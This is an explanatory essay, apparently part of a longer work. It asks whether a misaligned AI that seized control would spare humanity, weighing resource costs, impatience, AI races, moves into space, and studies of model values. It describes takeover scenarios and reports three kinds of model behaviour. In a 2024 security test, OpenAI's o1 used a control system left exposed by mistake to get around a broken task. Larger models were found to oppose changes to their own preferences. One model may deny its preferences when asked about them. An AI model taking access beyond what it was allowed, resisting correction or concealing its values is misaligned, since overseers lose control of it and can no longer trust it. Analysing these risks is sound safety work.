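Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault would never miss $77, but that is not enough to make him send it to a stranger. Yudkowsky is answering people who think the size of the solar system is enough to keep humanity safe, and he is right that it isn't. An AI would still need some other reason to want people alive, though the less it has to give up, the weaker that reason can be.

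Keeping humans alive may also take some of an AI's attention. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never get around to tiny goals that are unrelated to anything else they are doing, even when those goals need few resources, because organising the work takes more effort than the goal seems worth. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would neglect human survival in this way. An AI planning an industrial project on the scale of a planet would probably have capacity to spare.

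### Impatience

An AI loses little by waiting only if it values a galaxy settled in five billion years about as much as one settled tomorrow. If it instead values everything 5% less for each year it has to wait, it loses about 0.4% of everything it hopes to gain by waiting a month, some 250 million times as much as a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt says that small motives to spare humans may no longer be enough if the AI would lose much more than a millionth of what it hopes to gain by waiting a month. A discount of 0.0012% a year is enough to make the loss a millionth.

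An AI that discounted the future at 5% a year would place almost no value on anything it got after a thousand years, including distant galaxies. It would weigh the loss from leaving humans alive against what it could build in the next few decades, mostly with the factories, mines and power stations on Earth. That makes people's land and sunlight much more valuable to it. They would also be much more valuable to an AI that wants Earth for its own sake. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn this planet in particular into a giant data centre.

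Greenblatt argues that an impatient AI gains less from taking over, especially if the takeover is slow, and is more likely to accept a deal that gives it something now. This makes takeovers by impatient AIs rarer, but doesn't help people if one succeeds.

### Sparing other animals as well

Another of Greenblatt's readers pointed out that an AI might care about living things without putting humans first. If it cared as much about whales or chimpanzees as about humans, shelters would work poorly, because whales need an ocean and most wild animals depend on thousands of other species. The AI would have to keep much of the planet intact. Greenblatt thought it natural for an AI to care more about what humans want, but he accepted the point.

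He estimates that leaving Earth intact, rather than keeping humans in shelters, could increase the AI's delay from one month to as much as three years. A patient AI would still lose less than a billionth of the galaxies it could reach, so concern for animals would rarely change its decision. Such concern could change the decision of an AI that discounted the future by 5% a year, because a three-year delay would reduce what it hoped to gain by about 14%, compared with 0.4% for a one-month delay.

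### Industrial races

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Expanding a few days faster barely increases the total resources the AIs will eventually have, but it can greatly increase one AI's share.

Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that double every month, and they will eventually divide the universe in proportion to the size of their industries. If one pauses for a month to shelter people while the other carries on, the second's industry becomes twice as large. The first AI ends up with a third of the universe instead of half, losing a third of what it would have had. That is about 20 billion times the proportion a lone AI would lose by pausing for a month. Even with a two-day pause, the first AI would lose about 2%. If industry doubled only once a year, it would lose about 3% by pausing for a month.

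| Who pauses for a month | What the pausing AI loses |
|---|---|
| A patient AI without rivals | 1 part in 60 billion |
| An AI that discounts the future by 5% a year | 0.4% |
| One of two rivals, with industry doubling every year | 3% |
| One of two rivals, with industry doubling every month | 33% |

An AI could try to shelter people without pausing its industrial growth. Once its industry was a thousand times the size of today's world economy, feeding and housing everyone might take only a thousandth of it. But its rival's factories would still be heating the planet, and many people might die before the AI's industry grew that large.

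*On Eating the Sun* describes the same pressure on a larger scale. AIs that act together might avoid decisions that are hard to reverse, such as using up a lot of energy quickly. But competing AIs have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines as fast as they can, because the one with more machines has the advantage. The competition could end if one AI won or if the strongest AIs began to cooperate.

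Soares doubts there will be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. That would keep what the AI gives up by sparing people close to the minimum, although he doesn't expect such an AI to want to spare them.

Rival AIs could also agree to pause together. Neither would fall behind, and each would lose only one part in 60 billion. An AI that cared slightly about people could easily compensate an indifferent rival for this small loss. But each would need to be sure that the other had really stopped. If industry doubled every month, an AI that secretly worked for two extra days would gain a hundredth of the universe.

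## Whether AIs would move into space and leave Earth to people

A patient AI without rivals would lose very little by sparing people, but it would still need a reason to accept the loss. Some writers think people would be safe even if AIs had no such reason. They expect advanced AIs to move into space, where conditions suit machines, and to ignore Earth because they have no use for it.

### Robots that depart

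*The Age of Robots*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993), predicted that machines would match human reasoning by about 2040. Machines would then do all the work, and people would live off taxes on robot-run companies. Voters would heavily tax large, dangerous plants on Earth, which would push the companies to do their biggest research projects in space. Sunlight is plentiful there, and a vacuum doesn't harm electronics. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could build everything else from local rock. People who wanted to turn themselves into machines would have to give up their legal rights and leave Earth too, with enough money to set up a home in space.

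In this future, people protect Earth by writing laws into the companies' software. Law-abiding companies suppress companies that break these laws, if necessary by defending the whole planet. But Moravec expected the laws to stop constraining a research division in space whose parent company had failed, because the division would keep redesigning itself far from any human voter.

In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired interview by Platt, Moravec calls these abandoned divisions "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He expected the robots to leave Earth, convert the materials around them into machines, then spread back towards Earth and eventually want the planet as well. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt, although he hoped the machines would later recreate people in simulations.

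Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, bases his argument more on the machines' own interests. In a 2017 speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he predicted that AIs would notice that most resources lie outside "our thin film of biosphere" and would spread across the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he adds that AIs that set their own goals will go wherever they can find matter and energy for more robots, more factories and bigger AIs.

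The LessWrong user archeon (2023) makes a more recent case for AIs moving to the Moon in *AI and Planet Earth are incompatible*, which points out that water, weather and strong gravity make building on Earth expensive. The physics supports the point about gravity, since launching a kilogram clear of the Moon takes about 2.8 million joules, compared with 63 million from Earth. A commenter replied that the Moon's extreme temperature swings are bad for silicon, and its two-week nights would also interrupt solar power. Archeon agreed about the temperatures but would still choose the Moon over Earth.

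Put together, the argument has three premises:

1. Space offers far more energy than Earth, and more room to get rid of heat.
2. AIs will therefore go there.
3. Once they have gone, they will have no use for Earth and will leave it alone.

### Going to space without leaving Earth

Space offers far more energy than Earth, so an AI that wants a lot of energy will have a strong reason to go there. But it has to start from Earth, where all the chip factories, power stations and launch sites are, and it needs capable robots. According to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT, Jürgen Schmidhuber is already talking* (2026), Schmidhuber told an audience in May 2026 that AI had not yet conquered the physical world.

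Materials on Earth also have the advantage of being nearby. People know that asteroids contain iron, but they get it from places like Australia, where they already have mines, railways and ports. Better technology would make mining easier for an AI on Earth as well as on asteroids.

An AI could expand on Earth and in space at the same time. Suppose it starts with all of today's industry on Earth and an industry in space a thousandth as large. Industry on Earth doubles every year, and industry in space doubles every six months. The size of industry in space relative to Earth's then doubles each year, so it catches up after ten years, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. By then industry on Earth has also grown a thousandfold. If its energy use has grown in step, its waste heat will eventually warm the planet by about 8 °C, even without feedbacks. If industry in space starts a million times smaller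 than Earth's, it needs 20 years to catch up, and the heat kills people on Earth well before that.

This example assumes that the AI keeps expanding on Earth as fast as it can. An AI that put each new machine wherever it would multiply fastest might soon stop building here and use Earth's factories only to launch more equipment. The departure argument is most plausible in this case. Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm, built from Mercury, would require very little from Earth. But an indifferent AI would make this choice only if it was efficient, and would otherwise keep expanding on Earth even when that became dangerous for people.

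Even an AI that built mainly in space might later want Earth's matter. The table compares the main solid bodies of the inner solar system.

| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Energy to lift 1 kg into space, in millions of joules |
|---|---|---|
| All the asteroids in the main belt | 0.0004 | almost none for most of them |
| The Moon | 0.012 | 2.8 |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 9 |
| Mars | 0.11 | 13 |
| Venus | 0.82 | 54 |
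| Earth | 1 | 63 |

Earth contains about half of all this rock and metal, but it is also the hardest place to get them from, so an AI that started with the easiest sources would probably use it last. That could still be soon. If an industry doubled every year and had already used up everything in the table except Venus and Earth, it would use up Venus in about two and a half more years. Real progress would probably be slower, because taking a planet apart produces a lot of heat. Lifting all of Earth's matter away against its own gravity would take about a week of the Sun's total energy output, which an AI with a Dyson swarm could supply.

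A more hopeful essay, published in 2025 by the online magazine Mindplex, expects most AIs to move to other stars and leave the whole solar system to biological humans. Those AIs would be giving up the Sun, by far the richest source of matter nearby. The essay expects them to do so as humanity's "mind children", who have room in their civilization for ordinary people. On this view, people survive because the AIs are friendly, much more than because space is large.

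### What the Arnault analogy refutes

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on sunlight answers the simplest form of the argument that AIs would leave Earth to people. He attributes it to "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The post he answered denied that anybody could make an AI care about people, and relied entirely on the size of the solar system. He replied with the comparison to Bernard Arnault, who doesn't hand over $77 just because he has $170 billion.

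The dispute is easier to follow with two quantities. Let *c* be the share of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing Earth, and let *v* be the largest share it would give up to keep people alive. The AI spares Earth when:

v > c

A larger universe makes *c* smaller but does not change *v*. If *v* is zero, the AI will not accept any loss. The analogy is meant to establish only this, and it does. Yudkowsky adds that even a billionaire who spent at random would probably never pay for one particular thing. Arnault's fortune would cover about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, but there are far more than 2.2 billion ways to spend $77.

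The analogy does not apply to an AI with a *v* of one in a billion, which would give up the sunlight that reaches Earth, half a billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one. He thinks developers can't make an AI want people to survive, but says this is a separate and longer argument. Whether training might accidentally produce a slight concern for people is also a separate question.

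Readers objected to the analogy in the LessWrong discussion *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. One pointed out that Arnault gives to charity, and another put the total at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. Somebody who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. But he chooses the causes, such as the restoration of Notre-Dame, which fits Yudkowsky's point that money goes where its owner wants. His giving also shows that a very rich person can have many wishes, some of them generous, which is a reason not to assume that *v* is zero.

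Another reader proposed a different comparison. Suppose Arnault seizes your company, which earns $77 a year, and builds it into one that earns $170 billion a year. You then ask him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve. Most people would find this request much harder to refuse than a stranger's, because he took the money from you. This comparison describes humanity's position better, but it would persuade only someone who thinks taking is worse than failing to give, and an AI that didn't care about people wouldn't care about that distinction.

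Readers also disagreed about whether humans would have a special claim to a planet. One imagined a future AI saying that if it gave humans a planet, every earlier generation of AIs would want one too. Another answered that humans are unusual because they created the first AIs. That difference would matter only if the AI cared about its origins.

The analogy is imperfect because Arnault keeps his $77 by doing nothing, whereas an AI may have to act to take Earth from people. One commenter doubted that an AI could kill humans without using any resources. If fighting them used more resources than Earth was worth, *c* would be negative, and even an indifferent AI would leave the planet alone. Others replied that sufficiently advanced weapons would reduce the resources needed to almost nothing.

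The objection is reasonable for a weak AI that can build elsewhere. It fails once AIs are enclosing the Sun, because people would die if the AIs kept building, and leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would take extra effort.

### AIs that want only a little

People might also be safe if AIs wanted so little that they never needed most of Earth. The economist Noah Smith gives this as one reason he is not very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity (*My thoughts on AI safety*, 2025). He argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself completely satisfied and would then have no use for unlimited water, energy or land (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, 2025). He suggests that developers might deliberately let a fairly smart AI turn itself into "a harmless stoner" in this way.

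Smith thinks people are already moving in this direction, because rich societies now spend more of their extra income on services than on goods. But the United Nations Environment Programme estimates that humanity as a whole extracts more than three times as much raw material each year as it did in 1970. An AI might also refuse to change its goals. If it wants to build as many telescopes as possible, it can predict that a contented version of itself would build fewer, which it would now consider a bad result. Even an AI that did make itself content might seize power so that nobody could switch it off or change it back.

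Yudkowsky's main reply to hopes of this kind is that developers would replace an AI that left people alone. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would continue. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer and make scientific discoveries, and he thinks an AI that gives up easily can't do either. The only solution he sees is an international treaty that stops the development of superintelligence everywhere.

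Yudkowsky's example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a fault had prevented the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. He argues that the model persisted because training on hard problems had rewarded it for noticing errors and trying other approaches, not because OpenAI had trained it specifically to do this.

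This is good evidence that training for ability also produces persistence. It is weaker evidence of unlimited ambition, because the testers had given the model a small goal that it could finish, and a system can work extremely hard on a limited task without pursuing any goal beyond it.

Yudkowsky offers two more technical arguments for expecting ambition. A lazy AI might find that the easiest way to get something done is to build an assistant that isn't lazy. And if training gives an AI a hundred different goals, one of them will probably be a goal that it can always advance a little further with more energy. If each goal had an independent 95% chance of having a natural limit, the chance that all hundred did would be:

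0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%

The goals might not be independent, however. A training method that limited one of them could limit most of the others too.

AIs that want little are less likely to take over, so those that do will be more ambitious on average than AIs in general. Modest ambitions among AIs therefore reduce the chance of a takeover more than they reduce the share of people who would die in one.

The earlier recalculation of Greenblatt's figures assumed that a tenth of the AIs that would otherwise cause mass death through industry never expand fast enough to do so. If the share were instead half, because the AIs wanted little or built almost entirely in space, the chance of extinction given a takeover would fall from 22% to 16%. Expected fatalities would fall from 50% to 44%, but many people would still die while the AIs were seizing power.

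### Computing in orbit

Companies have begun to plan data centres in space. Ma (2026), in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, reports that Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, expects orbit to hold more AI computing capacity than Earth within five years because he thinks computing there will be much cheaper. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose. Google announced in late 2025 that it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

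The hardware in orbit was far behind these plans when Musk spoke. The start-up Starcloud had launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, in November 2025 and had trained a small language model on it. The chip draws up to 700 watts. Companies now plan billion-watt data centres on the ground, each drawing the same power as about 1.4 million H100s running at that maximum.

In a suitable orbit, a solar panel receives sunlight almost all the time and collects roughly five to eight times as much energy as it would on the ground. Cooling is harder in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A flat radiator at 60 °C gives off at most about 1,400 watts per square metre, counting both sides. A billion-watt data centre would therefore need at least 0.7 square kilometres of radiator and more than three square kilometres of solar panels. Structures this large are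 physically possible, so the main question is how cheap launches become.

None of this shows what a misaligned AI would do, because Musk and Google are choosing sites for their machines based on cost, and the AIs have no say. Both are also building on the ground as fast as they can, which is some evidence that a move into space need not reduce activity on Earth. Satellites in low orbit wear out within several years and their replacements come from factories on Earth, so an AI running on them would still need those factories.

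In the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, Smith recommends developing space faster so that humans and AIs compete less for resources. This would reduce what an AI loses by sparing Earth, especially in the early years, when most of its industry would otherwise be on Earth. It could help with an impatient AI that cared a little about people, but not with one that didn't care about them at all. Faster space development would also give a rogue AI somewhere to build that people would struggle to reach.

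### Human settlements off Earth

Some people might survive a takeover because they already lived away from Earth. Noema's *The Future Of Space Is More Than Human* recounts that the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed space habitats for millions of people in the 1970s. Nobody has built one. Only a handful of people live in orbit today, and they depend on regular deliveries from Earth. The longest stay on another world is the 75 hours that two Apollo 17 astronauts spent on the Moon.

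Even if it were never attacked, a space settlement would have to survive without Earth. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) discusses enclosed habitats that would recycle everything their inhabitants need, but accepts that machines are far ahead of people in space. In the closest test on Earth, eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a giant greenhouse in Arizona, in 1991. Over sixteen months the oxygen in their air fell from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump in more.

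Even if only a few thousand people survived the Toba eruption, as Centauri Dreams (2013) claims, they had air, water and wild food. Settlers on Mars would need working pumps, airtight seals and electronics to keep breathing. A few thousand settlers might be enough to avoid inbreeding, but they would be far too few to make this equipment without supplies from Earth. Musk has said that a self-sufficient city on Mars would need about a million people.

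Distance would give settlers in space some protection from a war or an epidemic on Earth. It would protect them much less from an AI, which could use radio to attack the computers that control a settlement's air. If the departure argument is right about where AIs want to build, settlers would also be living in the places AIs wanted most. Moravec expected the machines to take the materials and energy of anyone in space who fell behind them, though he thought a few people might escape beyond the solar system.

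Settlers would find it difficult to escape an AI that chose to pursue them. After a century at 1% of the speed of light, their ship would be one light year away, and a probe launched then at half the speed of light would catch it in about two years. An indifferent AI might not chase the ship, but it could still expand to the settlers' destination before they arrived.

A settlement that did survive could prevent extinction while saving almost none of the people now alive. Suppose 5,000 people live in a self-sufficient colony, and it has a 10% chance of lasting in futures where everyone on Earth dies. With Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given a takeover:

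reduction in the chance of extinction = 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5 percentage points

expected number of extra survivors = 0.025 × 5,000 = 125 people

The 125 people are less than two millionths of one per cent of humanity. To lower expected fatalities by one percentage point at the same odds, 3.2 billion people would have to live away from Earth. Someone who cares mainly about future generations might still think the colony well worth building, since its descendants could eventually number in the billions.

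## Whether a misaligned AI would care slightly about humans

A patient AI without rivals would lose perhaps a billionth of its resources by sparing people, so even a very weak motive could save them. The simplest such motive would be slight concern for them. Paul Christiano thinks training could easily produce that much concern by accident, but Nate Soares thinks producing it would be almost as hard as giving an AI all the right aims.

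### Christiano's argument

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that an AI would gain so little by killing people that even a tiny preference about them would outweigh the gain. He thinks most human societies would spend much more than $100 a year, about a trillionth of the roughly $100 trillion humanity produces annually, on each of a long list of minor goals, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting traditional gods that they are fairly sure don't exist.

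Space agencies already try to protect alien life that may not exist. NASA steered its Galileo probe into Jupiter in 2003 and its Cassini probe into Saturn in 2017, partly so that neither could carry germs from Earth to a moon that might have life of its own. The motive was partly scientific, since such germs would also confuse later searches for life.

Christiano also expects most minds to have messy preferences. He sees humanity as an obvious thing for an AI to have some preference about, since people built it, talked to it and once seemed to be important actors in its world. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI cares about people a little, but not a chance as low as 10%.

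The more separate concerns a mind has, the likelier it is that one of them protects people. Suppose an AI has a hundred minor concerns, each with an independent 2% chance of doing so:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

Yudkowsky uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that at least one of an AI's many goals will have no natural limit. Both arguments could be right about the same AI, which would then take over the universe but spare Earth. However, if all hundred concerns came from the same source, and either all or none of them protected people, the chance that any did would still be 2%.

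A tiny preference could also be harmful. One of Greenblatt's readers suggested that an AI might have a slight wish to make Earth beautiful, cure cancer or maximise obedience to the law, and might kill everyone in satisfying it. Greenblatt replied that an AI could remake the planet and still keep people alive using very few resources. This reply works for wishes about Earth but not for wishes about the people themselves.

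### Whether human kindness is a fluke

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds available to compare with an AI. In the discussion of Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano estimates that people would spend more than a millionth of their resources giving weaker creatures what those creatures want. He finds it odd to be 90% confident that an AI would be a million times less generous.

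One reply is that human kindness came from a series of evolutionary accidents, of which Yudkowsky lists about ten. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours, usually lived among allies, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that a very different mind would fill in all these details differently, and that people would probably not recognise the result as niceness.

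Christiano answers that a long list of causes makes kindness more likely to appear elsewhere, provided that each cause adds some kindness by itself. Suppose there are ten possible causes, and another kind of mind has an even chance of having each:

chance of having none of the ten = 0.5¹⁰ = 1 in 1,024

Nearly every mind will be slightly kind if any one of the ten causes is enough, but only one in 1,024 will be if kindness requires all ten. People are often kind to animals that can't return favours and aren't relatives, which suggests that not every cause has to apply in every case. But humans have all ten in their history, so their behaviour can't show what happens in a mind that lacks most of them.

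Training could also make AIs kind. Language models learn to imitate human writing, and companies reward them for treating users well. Greenblatt thinks such training is reasonably likely to produce a small preference for respecting people's wishes, even if companies do only what commercial success requires.

Christiano finds one counterargument partly convincing. Evolution shaped human feelings before people were clever enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. Long training on tasks where kindness is a serious disadvantage would eventually remove it. However, spending a trillionth of one's resources on others is such a small disadvantage that training would rarely select against a willingness to do it.

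### Respect for beings already present

An AI might spare people without placing any special value on humans. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI trained on human culture could learn to respect the boundaries of other beings, much as people learn to respect those of their neighbours. Such an AI would leave humans alone because they were already here, and would do the same for a planet of intelligent octopuses, but it would not want to create humans if there were none.

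The commenter also argues that an AI that objected to wiping out humanity would avoid giving its more powerful successors goals that violated its standards, so the successors would be unlikely to wipe out humanity. This depends on the AI being able to control what its successors want, which human developers have not yet learned to do reliably.

Greenblatt asks what people would do if they met aliens who wanted to keep living on their own planet. He doubts that people would kill the aliens to turn the planet into computers. A reader objected with an imaginary species whose conventional morality requires everyone, including the children, to be turned into paperclips. Many humans would demand armed intervention, so their respect for other beings' wishes has limits. But the example is extreme, and the intervention would be meant to keep the children alive.

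Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects that after long reflection he would give no special weight to the beings alive in 2022 over others that could exist instead. An AI that reasoned this way could care a great deal about minds in general and still replace eight billion people with a larger number of happier ones. Christiano replies that such impartiality is rare outside utilitarian philosophy, and he doesn't think humanity as a whole would adopt it.

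### Soares's case that slight caring is hard to produce

Soares's claim is about what an AI would value after becoming extremely capable and examining its own aims. A developer has to give the AI the right idea of human welfare whether they want it to devote all of its resources to that welfare or only a billionth, because a billionth spent on the wrong thing saves nobody.

An AI could care about many wrong things. Soares imagines one that spends a trillionth of its resources on granting people's wishes, so that all but the most careful people ruin themselves. He also asks whether an AI that satisfies preferences would let a baby grow up.

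An AI that liked something about humans might build a substitute for them. Soares compares this to people who want to preserve nature but also to end the suffering of wild animals. They might alter the animals so much that only an imitation of nature was left. He says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. One of Greenblatt's readers noted that a plush toy can satisfy a desire for a pet.

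Christiano thinks this exaggerates how precise the concern has to be. When someone hates the help they are offered, ordinary people usually try something else. Even without a complete theory of what is good for people, an AI could notice that they don't want to die. This is a strong reply about whether people would survive, but Soares's argument is more convincing about whether they would have good lives, because that depends on many more details.

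The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them in some direction it preferred. He wasn't sure his confidence in his overall position was above 90%. His shift in view might not greatly reduce a forecast of deaths, since Greenblatt counts sufficiently extreme alterations as deaths.

Another commenter asked whether existing language models, which seem to care about people, are evidence against Soares's view. He replied that predicting what a caring person would say requires understanding human values but not sharing them. If a model did care about something, he would expect it to care about things that usually accompany human welfare but stop doing so once a powerful AI pursues them to extremes. He compared this to monkeys, which make sacrifices for their relatives in ways that spread their genes but have no concept of doing so. The commenter answered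 that language models, unlike monkeys, do learn the relevant concept, which gives later training something better to build on.

Grace (2022) similarly suggests, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, that an AI that learned values from enough examples might make only small mistakes. People who draw a face from memory may forget the nose, but an AI trained on photographs produces faces that almost always look normal. But generating a typical face is an easier test than the one Soares has in mind. An AI reshaping a planet to suit its values would be doing something closer to searching for the image that a recognition program rates most highly, and researchers who run such searches often get a pattern that no person would recognise as the object.

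### Peaches, apples and galaxies

Even an AI that preferred people to survive might not spare them. A reader of the notes published by Redwood Research gives the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. If both fruits cost the same, the shopper will buy only peaches, however large the budget is, and won't spend 1% of it on apples just because an apple is worth 1% as much.

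Suppose that sparing humanity means giving up one galaxy out of a billion. The AI values human survival at *h* galaxies, meaning that it would be equally happy with *h* extra galaxies to use as it liked. If it ranks the possible uses of each galaxy like the shopper, it spares people when:

h > 1

If it instead spends a fixed share *s* of its resources on human survival, it spares people when:

s > 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

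Under the first rule, the other 999,999,999 galaxies make no difference to the AI's decision. An AI that valued humanity as much as half a galaxy, or about fifty billion stars, would still let everyone die. Christiano's argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so takes a small share of its resources therefore works only if the AI at least partly follows the second rule.

Greenblatt agrees that an AI could follow the first rule, but he uses "slight caring" only for the second, which he thinks many people follow. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He accepts that an AI that judged only the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the humans who were using some of it.

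There are several ways a mind could end up spending a fixed share. One is diminishing returns. If *x* is what the AI spends on its main goal and *y* is what it spends on people, suppose it maximises:

(1 − s) × ln(x) + s × ln(y)

The best choice is then to spend the share *s* on people, whether the AI owns one planet or a billion galaxies. Greenblatt says his argument doesn't need this assumption. A mind might also work like a committee in which a small faction controls a small part of the budget. Or it might follow a rule about how it gets things. A shopper who wants only peaches may still refuse to steal them from a neighbour's tree. An AI might likewise refuse to take Earth from the people who live on it, because that resembles stealing.

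The reader who proposed the example accepted that fixed shares describe people and committee-like minds fairly well, but thought they fit AIs produced by reinforcement learning poorly, because it trains a system to get the highest score it can. Another reader called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to use its resources this way. He thought a mind that generally ignored what its resources could achieve would be much less capable. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would treat its major goals like that, but wasting a billionth of its resources on one minor goal would hardly affect its performance.

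A third reader pointed out that even under the second rule, humans would compete with the AI's other minor concerns. If the AI had a billion such concerns and gave each a billionth of its resources, it would have nothing left for its main goals. So it would have to give each concern less, and humans might no longer get enough.

The first reader also noted that sparing Earth takes many decisions. An AI that usually prefers something else might choose to help people when someone asks it a quick question, yet change its mind later. If it had a 90% chance of sticking to the plan at each of fifty steps, the chance that it would finish would be:

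0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5%

An AI that made one firm commitment and handed the work to a dedicated system would avoid most of this risk.

### Neglect and erratic behaviour

Christiano's $100 a year illustrates Greenblatt's worry that an AI might never get around to such a minor goal. That sum would be trivial for humanity, but it would pay for at most a few hours or days of one person's work.

A decision to help can also come too late. In early 2009 scientists urged the Australian government to capture the last Christmas Island pipistrelles, which are tiny bats, and breed them in captivity. The government approved the attempt in July. By August the team could find only one bat and failed to catch it, and nobody has recorded the species since. The government was willing to try to save the bats but didn't care enough to hurry. An AI whose industry doubled every few months could make a similar mistake with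 people, although it would probably foresee the consequences much better than a government does.

All these arguments assume that the AI acts consistently on its preferences. Levin doubts that a rogue AI would, and another of Greenblatt's readers thinks it is very hard to predict how AIs will reason about their goals once they can. This reader thinks kindness is one of the motives of current language models, but gives about a 50% chance that a more capable AI will in effect pursue only its strongest motive. A weaker concern for people would then not affect what the AI does.

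Erratic behaviour could help people in the short term, since an AI with no lasting concern for them might spare them on a whim. Over a long period it is more likely to harm them, because they have to survive every year and an AI needs to kill them only once. If an erratic AI had a 1% chance each year of doing something that killed everyone, humanity's chance of lasting through the 300 years in Greenblatt's definition of extinction would be:

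0.99³⁰⁰ = 5%

### How present models weigh human lives

Researchers have begun to measure how language models value people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs taken from 500 short descriptions of events and asked which outcome the model preferred. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders and then fitted an average score μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that:

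chance of choosing x over y = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ is the standard function that turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If a model answered at random, the scores would predict its choices badly. The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also contradicted themselves, by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples.

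To compare the value of lives, the team asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve to each country:

score = a × ln(number of lives) + b

A model values two groups equally when their scores match. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

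These results are disturbing, but they only slightly weaken the small-preference argument. A model that values an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one still values both, and a tenth is far more than a billionth. The curve is also logarithmic, like the formula that produces fixed-share spending. But taken literally, it implies that increasing the number of people saved from one to ten is worth as much as increasing it from 800 million to eight billion. It also shows only how models compare numbers of lives, not whether they would give up resources to save any.

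Later work casts doubt on whether such numbers describe the model at all. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected more than 1.2 million choices in all, and compared those made while writing with answers to the question on its own.

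The models' broad ranking of kinds of outcome stayed much the same, but the exchange rates, including those between lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten lives to one into about four to one or 25 to one. In a separate test of preferences between countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the smallest model was the least. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a safety guarantee from one setting gives limited assurance in another.

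Small changes in wording also change models' answers. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with statements that people should, or should not, take an action. Small models endorsed the action 24% of the time when the statement said people should take it, but up to 100% of the time when it said they should not. Commercial models were mostly steadier, although agreement between models fell from 73% to 59% when the statement included a simple "not". People who read a sample of the answers confirmed that the instability was real but found that forcing models to agree or disagree had exaggerated it; *Utility Engineering* also relies on forced choices.

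A model's values can also be tested more indirectly, by checking whether they affect its work on something else. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate a quantity and told them that a good cause would receive a donation if the answer fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. An unbiased model would give the same estimate whichever side helped the good cause. One part of the study tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on nine questions with eleven versions of the bet. The paper's general conclusion, given in its subtitle, is that a model's answers are "silently shaped by its own values". This is better evidence than a stated choice that a preference affects what a model does, but the bets concern charities and other mild consequences, so they reveal little about how a model would treat people who stood in the way of something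 it wanted.

### Why the results may not carry over to stronger AI

Nearly all current models learn first from human writing. If later systems learn more from trial and error on difficult tasks, or if developers abandon imitation, those systems could care about people for different reasons or not at all. More capable systems may also revise their own aims, although Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their preferences. That opposition would help people if the preferences included concern for them and harm people otherwise.

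The experiments also test ordinary models, but an estimate of deaths in a takeover depends only on the AIs that take over. *Utility Engineering* found that more capable models generally disliked outcomes that gave AIs coercive power. An AI that took over either never had that dislike or had something that outweighed it, so it may differ from the tested models in other ways too.

Suppose 90% of powerful AIs would care slightly about people, and those AIs take over half as often as indifferent ones. The share of takeovers by AIs that care is then:

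(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 82%

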